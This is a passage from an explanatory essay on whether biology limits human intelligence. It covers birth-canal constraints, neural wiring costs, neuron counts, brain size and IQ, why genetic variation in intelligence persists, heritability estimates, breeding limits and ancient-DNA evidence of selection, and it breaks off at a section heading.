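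Researchers still disagree about what keeps the birth canal narrow. The traditional answer is that wide hips make walking inefficient, but laboratory studies have found little or no such effect. Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, measured the pelvis in X-ray scans of 31,115 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Narrower canals were associated with more obstructed labour and emergency Caesareans, and wider canals with more incontinence and prolapse, in which organs slip down through the muscles at the base of the pelvis. People with wider canals also walked more slowly and had more arthritis of the hip, but they had less back pain.

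These results come from people with modern diets and medicine. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* argues that prolapse and similar disorders, now mostly an inconvenience in rich countries, were probably severely harmful or even fatal in the past. Very large babies may have been rare before farming. So for foragers, a wide pelvis may have been more dangerous than it is today, and a narrow one less dangerous.

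#### Other mammals have difficult births too

Difficult birth is widespread among placental mammals, which is evidence against large brains and upright walking being its main causes. In *Humans are not unique*, Grunstra (2026) reviewed the veterinary, zoological and medical literature and found records of difficult birth in 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals, including wild animals in eight of them. Serious complications are recorded in up to 3 per cent of births in some wild populations, and the true rate is probably higher because biologists miss many cases. In one wild colony of fur seals, difficult births caused 16 per cent of the deaths of adult females during the breeding season. In three hunter-gatherer societies without obstetric care, a similar share of women's deaths, 10 to 15 per cent, was linked to pregnancy and birth.

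Grunstra proposes that the cliff-edge model applies to mammals generally. Larger newborns survive better, so selection pushes their size towards the limit of what the mother can deliver, whether or not the species has a large brain. Even whales and sea cows, which have no complete bony pelvis, sometimes have difficult births. The danger of human childbirth is therefore poor evidence that our brains in particular have reached a size limit.

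Squirrel monkeys have a tighter fit at birth than humans do. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compared newborn heads with the mother's pelvic inlet, the entrance to the bony canal, in 29 species. Humans have the tightest fit of any ape, because our newborns have large heads and our inlets are small for our body size. But in squirrel monkeys the newborn's head has nearly twice the area of the inlet. They can still give birth because the baby usually comes face first and the mother's pelvic joints loosen during labour, which can double the size of the opening. Even so, in one captive colony, 16 per cent of infants were stillborn and 34 per cent died within 100 days.

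We can't judge how dangerous birth is just from how tightly a baby's head fits through its mother's pelvis. Japanese macaques also have a tight fit, but Torres-Tamayo and colleagues cite 27 years of records on them with no deaths linked to birth. The head has to fit through the pelvis, but evolution has changed the pelvis's size and flexibility and the baby's position.

#### Does the mother's energy set the date of birth?

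In 2012, Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that newborns are helpless because the mother's metabolism, rather than the width of her pelvis, limits how long pregnancy can last. In their account, a pregnant woman can't sustain an energy use above about 2.1 times her normal resting rate, and labour begins when the growing fetus needs more energy than she can supply.

That ceiling came from a study of only 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, pooled 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries. In a third of the studies, the women's average energy use exceeded the supposed ceiling, and across all of them it kept rising towards the end of pregnancy instead of levelling off. Cordey and colleagues also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms, far more than an ordinary baby, to reach the ceiling at 40 weeks.

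Energy may still have some influence on when birth happens. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* points out that twins are born earlier and lighter than single babies, and triplets earlier still, well before any of them is too large for the birth canal. But twins of 2.5 kilograms each weigh 5 kilograms together, so most mothers of single babies are probably not near the limit of what they can supply. Washburn's explanation for early birth also has problems, since Xu and colleagues found no link between pelvic proportions and the length of pregnancy.

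The birth canal limits the newborn's brain more directly than the adult's. According to Cordey and colleagues, a human newborn's brain is only 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates. Most of our brain growth takes place after birth, when the pelvis can't obstruct it. If selection had strongly favoured larger adult brains, babies could have kept the same head size at birth and grown for longer afterwards. But that would have taken more energy, because parents would have had to spend more years feeding a helpless child whose brain uses a lot of it.

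### Wiring

Larger brains are also harder to wire, a problem that neither food nor surgery would solve. If every neuron connects directly to every other, ten neurons need 45 connections and twenty need 190. Doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of connections, so a large brain can't stay as fully connected as a small one.

Brains deal with this by grouping neurons into areas with many connections inside them and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this grouping explains much of the specialisation in large brains, including the different roles of the left and right hemispheres. He sees such specialisation largely as a way to reduce wiring, although biologists used to regard it as a mark of intelligence.

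The connections that remain have to be longer. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster, but doubles its energy use. If a brain became twice as long, wide and high, a signal crossing it would travel twice as far, so it would have to go twice as fast to arrive in the same time. The axon's width would have to double twice, because 1.4 times 1.4 is about 2. Each millimetre of axon would then use four times as much energy, and the axon would be twice as long, so the connection would use eight times as much energy.

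Myelin, a fatty insulation around many axons, makes this less severe, because signal speed in insulated axons rises roughly in proportion to their width. But thick axons and their insulation take up space, which pushes everything else further apart. Zhang and Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in 2000 and found that wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. When the volume of grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, doubles, the volume of white matter, which is mostly insulated axons, grows by a factor of about 2.3.

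Axons are thicker in larger brains, but not enough to prevent delays. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Primates have partly avoided the problem by keeping their neurons small. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which are packed less densely. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60 per cent more neurons. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found in 2007 that primate neurons are hardly any larger in larger brains, so doubling the brain's mass nearly doubles the number of neurons. According to a calculation in Scientific American, a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a human.

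Electrical noise limits how thin a neuron's axon can be. Neurons' signals depend on ion channels, tiny valves in the membrane that let charged atoms through, and heat makes these valves open at random. A signal in a thick axon needs many channels to open together, but in a very thin axon, one channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres. His 2005 paper with Faisal and White put the absolute limit lower, at about 100 nanometres. By his estimate, the thinnest axons in the brain already produce about six false signals per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but opening them to send a signal would take more energy.

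Of all the limits on the brain, this one comes closest to a law of physics, but it limits only how small the parts can be, not how many a brain can have or how well they work together. Laughlin expects diminishing returns to further growth but doubts that there is a hard ceiling.

Brain scans offer some evidence that direct connections matter for intelligence. In 2009 van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with higher IQs tended to have fewer intermediate stops on the paths between brain areas. Another group found a similar pattern for working memory in 29 people. Both studies were small and measured patterns of activity, so they can't show whether better wiring makes people more intelligent.

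### Did elephants, whales and humans reach the same ceiling?

If there is a maximum size for a working mammal brain, the human brain is far below it. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, an African elephant's about 4.6 and a sperm whale's about 8.

The animals might still have reached a common limit on the number of neurons. To count neurons, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into a uniform soup, stain the cell nuclei and count a sample. They found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, fewer than the 100 billion in older accounts. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The one elephant brain they counted had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps partly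 to control the trunk, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex.

The human cortex has nearly three times as many neurons as the elephant cortex, in about half as much tissue. This fits the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth's view that intelligence across species depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of signals between them.

Whales complicate that picture. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, well above the roughly 20 billion that similar methods give for humans. They counted cells in thin slices and scaled up. Herculano-Houzel has argued that the true number is far lower, which would put whales well below humans. If the higher count is right, the number of cortical neurons alone can't explain human abilities. Neither count suggests that the three groups stopped at a common number.

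Roth also noted that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have evolved very similar circuits for vision, smell and navigation, which could mean that evolution has little left to improve in the basic design. But brains that share a good circuit may still not have the best possible number of copies of it. Large differences in ability between mammals with similar circuits suggest that the number and arrangement of these copies matter a great deal.

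### Can energy alone explain the size of the human brain?

González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to calculate how large the human brain should be from the energy it uses and the energy it helps obtain. Like González-Forero's 2024 model, theirs divides a growing female's energy among her tissues. Her brain produces skills, which she uses to solve problems and obtain more energy. They took the energy needed to maintain each tissue from measurements of people, then varied the problems: finding food alone, finding food with partners, competing against other individuals, and competing alongside partners against another group.

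The model produced brains and bodies of human size when 60 per cent of the problems were ecological and faced alone, 30 per cent were cooperative, 10 per cent involved competition between groups, and none involved competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because people who can rely on a partner's skills have less need for their own.

This model is a good demonstration that known energy requirements can be enough to stop a brain growing at about our size, since it includes no birth canal or wiring delays. But the researchers searched for the mixture of problems that gave the right brain and body sizes, so the match isn't an independent test. "Skill" in the model is also an abstract quantity that nobody has measured in foragers, and the results depend on how steeply its returns diminish.

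In the 2024 model, by contrast, selection acts on fertility, and ecological problems and culture enlarge the brain by tying its development to fertility. The two models treat energy costs the same way but differ on whether selection favoured large brains at all. Both match human brain size, so that match can't show which account of selection is right.

### How much does brain size matter for IQ?

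Larger brains often go with more flexible behaviour across species, but among living people brain size is only weakly correlated with intelligence. MRI studies in the 1990s suggested a correlation with IQ of about 0.4. In 2015 Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. They also found that researchers had been more likely to report strong results than weak ones, which helps to explain the higher early figure. Nave and colleagues (2019) registered their analysis plan in advance and found a correlation of 0.19 in a single sample of more than 13,000 people from the UK Biobank.

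The lower figures may be slightly too low, because the UK Biobank used a short reasoning test that measures intelligence imprecisely, which weakens correlations. Gignac and Bates argued in 2017 that studies with thorough tests give a correlation close to 0.4. Even a correlation of 0.4 means that brain size accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in IQ, and a correlation of 0.24 means about 6 per cent.

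Among people of the same sex, one standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10 per cent of the average. If the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.24, a person whose brain is 10 per cent larger than average for their sex would have an expected IQ of about 104, or 106 if the correlation is 0.4. Men's brains are on average about 10 per cent larger than women's, but their average IQ scores are nearly the same, so extra volume does not automatically bring extra ability.

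Some of the correlation could also come from factors such as good childhood nutrition, which might improve both brain growth and test scores. Comparing siblings removes many of these differences between families. In a 2019 sibling study of about 1,000 people, Lee and colleagues found that the sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. This makes it more likely that size itself has a small effect, but siblings also differ genetically, and some gene variants could affect brain size and intelligence separately.

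If the effect is that small, a modestly larger brain would have made our ancestors only a little more intelligent, but would also have meant a childhood that needed more energy and a riskier birth. Selection could then have stopped enlarging the brain while the way it worked could still have improved a lot. Most of the differences in intelligence between people today must come from traits other than brain volume, and energy and birth limit those traits much less.

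## If intelligence was favoured, why do people still differ in it genetically?

Selection for a trait should gradually remove the genetic differences behind it, because helpful variants spread until everybody has them. Yet people still differ genetically in intelligence. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026) uses twin data to estimate that genes account for 66 per cent of the differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

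In 2006, Keller and Miller examined a similar puzzle: why mental disorders are heritable and common although they reduce fitness. They concluded that a steady supply of harmful mutations was the best explanation. In 2007, Penke, Denissen and Miller extended the argument to intelligence. They thought harmful mutations explain most genetic differences in intelligence, but that differences in personality persist because different personalities do best in different circumstances.

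If they are right about intelligence, raising it need not have a biological drawback.

### Four explanations

Mutation-selection balance is the easiest explanation to put into numbers. Suppose that a gene has a working version and a damaged version, and that q is the share of all copies that are damaged. In each generation, mutation damages a fraction μ of the working copies. Having two damaged copies lowers fitness by s, and having one lowers it by hs, where h is 0 if a single copy does no harm and 1 if it does as much harm as two. While damaged copies are rare, almost everyone who has one has only one, so selection removes a fraction hs of them in each generation. The share stops changing when mutation adds as many as selection removes, which means μ ≈ hs × q, or

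q ≈ μ/(hs)

If mutation damages one copy of a gene in 100,000 each generation and a damaged copy lowers fitness by 1 per cent, the share of damaged copies at equilibrium is 0.00001/0.01, or one in 1,000. About one person in 500 would carry one. If 5,000 genes affected the brain like this, the average person would carry ten damaged copies, and most people would carry between seven and thirteen. If each one lowered IQ by 2 points, the average person would score 20 points below someone with none, and these copies would make IQ vary between people with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

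This explanation predicts that the most harmful variants will be the rarest. It also predicts that children of related parents will score lower, because they more often inherit two damaged copies of the same gene. Joshi and colleagues found evidence of this in 2015, estimating that the children of first cousins would get about ten months less education and be 1.2 centimetres shorter.

Trade-offs can also maintain genetic differences, but only under special conditions. If a variant improves the brain but weakens the immune system, selection will normally spread or remove it, depending on which effect is larger. Both versions persist only if each does better when it is rare. The sickle-cell variant is the best-known example, because one copy protects against malaria but two cause a serious disease. If one copy of a variant raised fitness by 1 per cent and two were fatal, selection would hold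 the variant at a frequency of about 1 per cent.

In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander imagined that a genius might carry one copy of each of ten such variants, all of which raise intelligence and have a frequency of 10 per cent. He rejected the idea because the children of outstanding people don't seem to have unusually high rates of genetic disease. With his numbers, well over a third of a genius's children would inherit two copies of at least one variant, and people would probably notice. If each variant had a frequency of 1 per cent, only about 5 per cent of the children would, so his objection rules out common variants of this kind but not rarer ones.

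Selection may also act on so many variants at once that it hardly changes how common any of them is. If there were 10,000 variants with equal effects, each with a better and a worse version that were equally common, selection would only have to increase each better version from 50 per cent to about 50.35 per cent to raise the population's average by one standard deviation of the genetic differences. People would then still differ genetically almost as much as before. So if thousands of variants affect intelligence, selection can raise the average a long way before it runs short of variation, which would explain much of why genetic differences remain.

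Weak selection can also explain why an apparently helpful variant hasn't spread to everybody. Alexander discussed a variant worth about 0.3 IQ points. About 20 per cent of both Europeans and Japanese people have two copies, which corresponds to a frequency of roughly 45 per cent. He took this as a sign that the other version probably has some advantage of its own, but the variant could easily have no drawback and still be spreading. If an extra 15 IQ points raises fitness by 5 per cent, then 0.3 points raises it by 0.1 per cent, and the variant would need about 2,400 generations, or 60,000 years, to go from 45 to 90 per cent. Over a million years, though, even selection this weak would remove most of the variation, unless new mutations replaced it.

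Finally, selection may have changed direction. A variant that helped in one period and did harm in the next could last a long time, although one that helped on average would eventually replace the alternatives. Researchers can test this explanation directly by using ancient DNA to see whether such variants rose and fell in frequency.

### Evidence from rare variants

If selection had never acted on the variants behind intelligence, those whose rarer version makes up 0.1 to 1 per cent of copies would explain only about 2 per cent of the genetic differences, because so few people carry the rarer version. In *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, W. David Hill and colleagues studied about 7,000 unrelated Scottish adults and estimated that such variants explained 23 per cent of all differences in intelligence, nearly half of the 50 per cent they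 attributed to genes. The true figure could be as low as 5 per cent or as high as 40, but even 5 per cent would be more than expected without selection.

Hill and colleagues concluded that mutation-selection balance had maintained genetic differences in intelligence. But stabilising selection would also keep variants with large effects rare, by removing those that moved people far from the average in either direction. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether rare variants mostly lower intelligence, but Hill and colleagues' method couldn't show whether a variant raised or lowered it.

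Newer studies have sequenced people's genes to look for damaging variants. Among 438,285 people in the UK Biobank, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias*, found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants were associated with fluid intelligence. In all 26, the variants were associated with lower scores, typically by the equivalent of 4 to 15 IQ points. Fourteen of the genes were already known to cause developmental disorders. Many participants had never taken the test, so the team estimated their scores from other information. But damaging variants in these genes, taken together, were also associated with lower scores in two groups of British children who had all taken tests. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, found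 a similar pattern in 76,783 people without schizophrenia.

We would expect all 26 effects to be negative, since breaking a gene is much more likely to do harm than good. A better test is whether the genes that matter most for intelligence are also the ones in which selection has removed damage most strongly. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) reports this relationship in the UK Biobank. The result fits mutation-selection balance well, but it doesn't show that selection acted on intelligence. Damage to many of these genes causes serious illness in childhood, and selection could have removed it for that reason alone.

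Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants that change proteins also account for only about 1 per cent of the differences in adult cognitive performance. Most rare variants lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins, so studies of genes alone miss them. To include them, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank. Across 34 traits, variants with a frequency between 0.01 and 1 per cent accounted for about 22 per cent of the heritability the study found. For education the share was 43 per cent, the highest of any trait.

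Adding even rarer variants made little difference to most traits. The clearest exception was the number of children people had, the trait closest to fitness. Its estimated heritability rose from 7 to 13 per cent. We would expect this if selection quickly removes the mutations that most reduce fitness, but Wainschtein and colleagues advise caution because the same method gave impossible negative values for some other traits.

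Even if harmful mutations explain few of the differences between people, they could still lower everyone's intelligence. If everybody carried exactly ten equally harmful mutations, everyone would be less intelligent, but the mutations would cause no differences between people. When harmful mutations occur independently, the average number of IQ points lost equals the variance they cause divided by the effect of each one. If they caused one per cent of the variance in IQ, which is 2.25 points squared, the average loss would be about 0.6 points for mutations that each lower IQ by 4 points, and 4.5 points for mutations that each lower it by half a point.

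These studies support a mixture of explanations. Harmful mutations clearly cause some of the differences, but common variants with tiny effects seem to cause at least as many, and weak selection explains those variants better. There is little direct evidence that trade-offs preserve many variants. If they did so strongly, geneticists would expect some common variants to have noticeable effects. But according to Hill and colleagues, the common variants that earlier studies had linked to intelligence each explained only about 0.02 per cent of the differences.

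### Why do twin and DNA estimates disagree?

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation in identical twins' scores and the correlation in fraternal twins' scores. If those correlations are 0.75 and 0.45, the estimate is 60 per cent. Estimates for intelligence rise from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 60 per cent in adulthood, according to Malawsky and colleagues.

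Researchers can also estimate heritability directly from DNA. The most careful designs compare siblings or account for the parents' DNA. Because chance determines which half of a parent's genes a child inherits, these designs can separate the effects of the child's own genes from those of the family's circumstances. They give much lower estimates.

| What researchers measured | Share of differences attributed to genes | Source |
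|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, from studies of twins and siblings | about 60–80% | van den Berg and colleagues |
| A short reasoning test, from relatives in the UK Biobank | 41% | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| The same test, from the whole genomes of unrelated people | 33% | Wainschtein and colleagues |
| The same test, from common variants in the general population | 16–23% | van den Berg and colleagues |
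| Intelligence tests, from common variants within families | about 19–21% | van den Berg and colleagues |

Much of this gap probably comes from the test. When people take the UK Biobank test twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.6, so a large part of any single score is noise or temporary variation, which genes can't explain. Dividing by 0.6 roughly corrects for this and raises the 33 per cent from whole genomes to about 55 per cent and the 41 per cent from relatives to about 68 per cent. A within-family estimate of 20 per cent would become about 33 per cent, and it would still leave out rare variants.

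Bias may also explain part of the gap. Twin estimates will be too high if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, or if combinations of genes have effects that identical twins share but fraternal twins mostly don't. DNA estimates from unrelated people can also be too high. Wainschtein and colleagues corrected their estimate for fluid intelligence after finding that local geography had inflated it, because people in different parts of Britain differ slightly in both their genes and their circumstances. Malawsky and colleagues found that genetic scores predicted children's IQ less well once they accounted for the parents' scores.

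Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* says both sides of the heritability debate think the whole-genome study settled it, but they disagree about what it showed. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reports that three different DNA methods all give an average heritability of around 30 per cent across many traits. We can infer little about intelligence in particular from that average, and The Infinitesimal also notes that estimates for single traits are often still very uncertain. Allowing for the poor test, a figure of around 50 per cent for adults would fit most of the evidence. Even 20 per cent would leave plenty of variation for selection to act on.

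### Could existing variants produce an IQ of 1,600?

Some writers argue that people already carry enough helpful variants between them to produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Suppose again that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that the better and worse versions of each are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each, or 20,000 in total, so a person's number of better copies varies like the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses. The average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is √(20,000 × ¼), or about 71. A genome with only better copies would have 10,000 more than average, putting it 10,000/71, or about 141, standard deviations above the mean. For n variants, the gap is √(2n) standard deviations.

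These standard deviations measure only genetic differences. If heritability is 50 per cent, they amount to about 100 standard deviations of IQ, or an IQ of about 1,600. Nobody comes near this by chance. The luckiest of eight billion people would be a little more than six genetic standard deviations above the average, and only about 52 per cent of their copies would be the better ones.

This style of argument comes from Stephen Hsu, who estimated that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he cited research indicating that genetic effects on complex traits are mainly additive, meaning each variant has roughly the same effect regardless of the person's other variants.

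The result depends heavily on how common the worse versions are, and therefore on why people differ. If the worse version of each variant has a frequency of q, the best genome lies √(2nq/(1 − q)) standard deviations above the average. With 10,000 variants, lowering q from 50 to 10 per cent reduces the distance from 141 standard deviations to 47. At 0.1 per cent, the frequency that mutation-selection balance gave in the earlier example, the distance is only about 4.5, because the average person would have just 20 harmful copies to remove. There could be far more than 10,000 rare variants, which would increase the distance again, but we can't assume that all the variation comes from common variants.

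Even if all 10,000 variants were common, additivity among living people wouldn't show that the best genome would work. Suppose that a person's variants add up to x standard deviations above the average, but that their real ability is

x − x²/100

because the variants interfere with one another slightly. At x = 2, the interference costs only 0.04 standard deviations, or less than one IQ point. Additive effects would explain 99.98 per cent of the genetic differences in the population, and hardly any study could detect the remainder. Yet ability would peak at x = 50, where it would be only 25 standard deviations above the average. By x = 100 it would be back to average, and at 141 it would be far below anything a living person could have.

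Biologists already have evidence that adding up the effects of common variants fails to predict traits accurately at the extremes. In *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the top and bottom 1 per cent of people in the UK Biobank with what common variants would predict for 74 physical and mental traits. In 68 of the traits, people at one or both extremes departed from the prediction, usually because they had fewer of the relevant common variants than expected. Rare variants with large effects seem to explain much of this, and their effects can still be additive. But in ten cases people had more of the common variants than expected, which could be a sign of interactions. Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale*, also report that rare variants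 cause departures from additivity. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* argues more generally that scores which only add up variants can't capture such interactions.

Researchers also don't know exactly which variants to choose. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant associated with intelligence may only be a marker for a nearby one that affects it. Some associations reflect the parents' behaviour or where people live, and choosing those variants would not raise the child's intelligence. If researchers chose the better version 60 per cent of the time, the resulting genome would be 28 standard deviations above the average in the simple model instead of 141.

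The variants also affect other traits, as Myers argued with his comparison to a racing car. Alexander replied that someone with an IQ of 150 whose variants had been chosen deliberately should have about as many drawbacks as someone born with that IQ, and that most parents would be happy with such a child. This is a good reply for an IQ of 150, because people with that score exist and are usually healthy. But nobody has ever had 15,000 better copies out of 20,000, so we can't know from experience what other effects that many would have.

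An IQ of 1,600 doesn't have a clear meaning either, because IQ only ranks people and no test could distinguish 1,600 from 600. The same calculation gives a biologically impossible result for height, which also depends on roughly 10,000 variants. With a heritability of 70 per cent, the best genome for height would produce a person about 10 metres tall, whose bones would break under the body's weight.

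### How far have breeders gone?

Defenders of the argument can point to animals and crops in which breeders have pushed a trait far beyond its original range. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil content of its kernels. After about a century of selection, oil content had risen from around 5 per cent to around 20 per cent, well above that of any of the original plants and by most estimates more than 20 genetic standard deviations above their average.

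Chickens have changed just as much. In a study published in 2014, Zuidhof and colleagues raised three strains of chicken on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds from a 1957 strain weighed an average of 0.9 kilograms, and birds from a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kilograms. If the standard deviation of the older strain was about 10 per cent of its average weight, the newer birds were roughly 36 standard deviations heavier. Interactions between genes didn't halt the change in either trait at six standard deviations, or even at twenty.

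This is strong evidence against the idea that the most intelligent living people are near a genetic ceiling. But breeders reached these results gradually, which gave new mutations time to contribute. In every generation they measured the animals again and bred from those healthy enough to reproduce, so selection removed combinations of variants that didn't work. Someone who assembled a genome all at once from today's estimates would have none of these checks. Even with them, fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, and breeders have to restrict the parents' food to keep them fertile.

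Some traits have responded much less to breeding. People have bred racehorses for speed for about three centuries, yet winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly improved since about 1950. Natural selection had already favoured speed in wild horses for millions of years, whereas wild chickens never benefited from weighing 4 kilograms at eight weeks old. If natural selection favoured intelligence in our ancestors for a similarly long time, breeding for it might be more like breeding horses for speed than chickens for weight.

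## Has selection on human intelligence stopped?

If natural selection had already raised human intelligence about as far as it could, as it may have done with speed in horses, average intelligence should have stopped changing genetically. Researchers have looked for signs of continuing change in fossil skulls, ancient DNA and the number of children people have today.

### Brain size in the fossil record

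About three million years ago, *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton Lucy, had a brain of about 450 millilitres, a little larger than a chimpanzee's. Early *Homo erectus*, nearly two million years ago, had a brain of 600 to 900 millilitres. By half a million years ago some human populations averaged about 1,200, and the average today is about 1,350. In 2024 Püschel and colleagues found that most of this growth happened gradually within species, not in jumps when new species appeared.

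The brain's growth was extremely slow by a breeder's standards. One standard deviation of brain volume is about 10 per cent of the average, so tripling the brain takes between 11 and 12 successive increases of that size. Spread over 120,000 generations, that is about one ten-thousandth of a standard deviation per generation. Selection was probably stronger at some times and absent at others, but there are too few fossils to tell.

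The growth then stopped or nearly stopped. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco suggest that early *Homo sapiens* had brains within the modern range about 300,000 years ago. Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, had brains that averaged between 1,400 and 1,500 millilitres, at least as large as the average today. *Homo sapiens* in Europe 30,000 years ago had brains of about the same size.

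Researchers disagree about whether human brains have shrunk since then. In 1988 Maciej Henneberg compared more than 12,000 skulls from Europe and North Africa, and concluded that men's brains had shrunk by about 10 per cent since the end of the Ice Age, and women's by more. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the decline began only about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely more on what others knew. Villmoare and Grabowski replied in 2022 that more than half of the 987 skulls in that analysis came from the past century, and only 23 from the period that mattered most. When they reanalysed the data, they found no decline. DeSilva's team still maintains that brains are smaller than in the Ice Age, but accepts that when and why they shrank are open questions.

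Even if brains did shrink, that might be weak evidence of a decline in intelligence. Bodies also became smaller after the Ice Age, and smaller bodies usually have smaller brains. If the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.24, a 10 per cent fall in volume would predict a fall of less than 4 IQ points.

Volume is a poor guide to ability for other reasons too. The novelists Ivan Turgenev and Anatole France had brains of about 2 kilograms and about 1 kilogram respectively. On the Indonesian island of Flores, archaeologists have found stone tools alongside the remains of *Homo floresiensis*, whose brain was no larger than Lucy's. A skull also preserves only the size and outer shape of the brain, and almost no evidence of how its neurons were connected. In 2018 Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz found that the human brain reached its present rounded shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago,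 long after it had reached its present size. The brain therefore kept evolving after its size stopped increasing, and some of that evolution could have affected intelligence.

### Ancient DNA from 15,836 people

DNA from old skeletons lets researchers follow the variants directly. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people. The data were new for 10,016 of the ancient people.

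A variant can become more common because it helps its carriers, by chance, or through migration. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas moved into Europe, and in many places they supplied 40 to 80 per cent of the later population's DNA. Their arrival changed the frequency of nearly every variant, useful or not.

David Reich, who leads the laboratory behind the study, explained the solution in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. He compared the region to an archipelago of small populations, each fairly isolated for a few hundred years between migrations. If a variant becomes slightly more common in Britain, Hungary and most of the other populations, chance is unlikely to be the cause. In practice, Akbari and colleagues predicted each variant's frequency from how closely all the people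 were related, then tested whether knowing when people had lived improved the prediction.

A simple trend line suggested that variants linked to height had changed in frequency far more than chance could explain. After this correction for ancestry, there was no clear trend.

The team found 479 places in the genome where they estimated the probability of directional selection at above 99 per cent. A looser threshold gave 7,689 places outside a group of immune genes, and the team expects about half of these to reflect real selection. Earlier scans of ancient DNA had found far fewer. The first, in 2015, reported 12, and one in 2024 reported 21. Earlier studies had reported 38 places outside the immune genes, but 20 of them failed the new test, apparently in most cases because those studies had not fully corrected for population mixture. Directional selection accounted for only about 2 per cent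 of all the changes in the frequency of genetic variants, and most of the rest came from chance and migration.

### How fast can selection spread a variant?

Suppose that each copy of a variant raises fitness by a fraction s. Selection then multiplies the variant's odds, p/(1 − p), by about 1 + s in every generation. The number of generations it needs to go from a frequency of p₀ to a frequency of p₁ is therefore about

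t = ln[(p₁/(1 − p₁)) × ((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / s

Going from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 1:1, and the natural logarithm of 9,999 is 9.21. Dividing that by the advantage gives the approximate number of generations needed. An advantage of 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, the figure Bostrom and colleagues cited, and one of 0.86 per cent takes about 1,070.

The median selection coefficient that Akbari and colleagues found outside the immune genes was also 0.86 per cent. But they measured time in units of two generations, so their figure corresponds to an advantage of about 0.43 per cent per copy in each generation. At that rate, the same change takes about 2,140 generations, or 62,000 years if a generation lasts 29 years.

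Ten thousand years is about 345 generations. In that time, an advantage of 0.43 per cent multiplies a variant's odds by about 4.4, which would raise its frequency from 3.3 to 13 per cent. Selection of this strength could have changed a population noticeably since the start of farming, but it couldn't have spread a new mutation to most people.

Over a longer period it would have had large effects. The ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated at least 1,500 generations ago. A variant that had this advantage in only one of the two populations would have risen from 1 per cent to about 87 per cent there. If hundreds of variants had done so, there should be many that nearly everyone has in one population and nearly nobody has in the other, but geneticists have found very few.

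Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection changed over time. About a third of the variants it recently favoured are the original human versions of their genes, and another third are about ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them this strongly. The anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2007 from the DNA of living people. Hawks's *How human evolution has been speeding up* reports that they found so many young, rapidly spreading variants that selection must have accelerated in the past 40,000 years. He attributes this to new ways of life and to larger populations, in which more useful mutations arise.

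### What happened to variants linked to intelligence?

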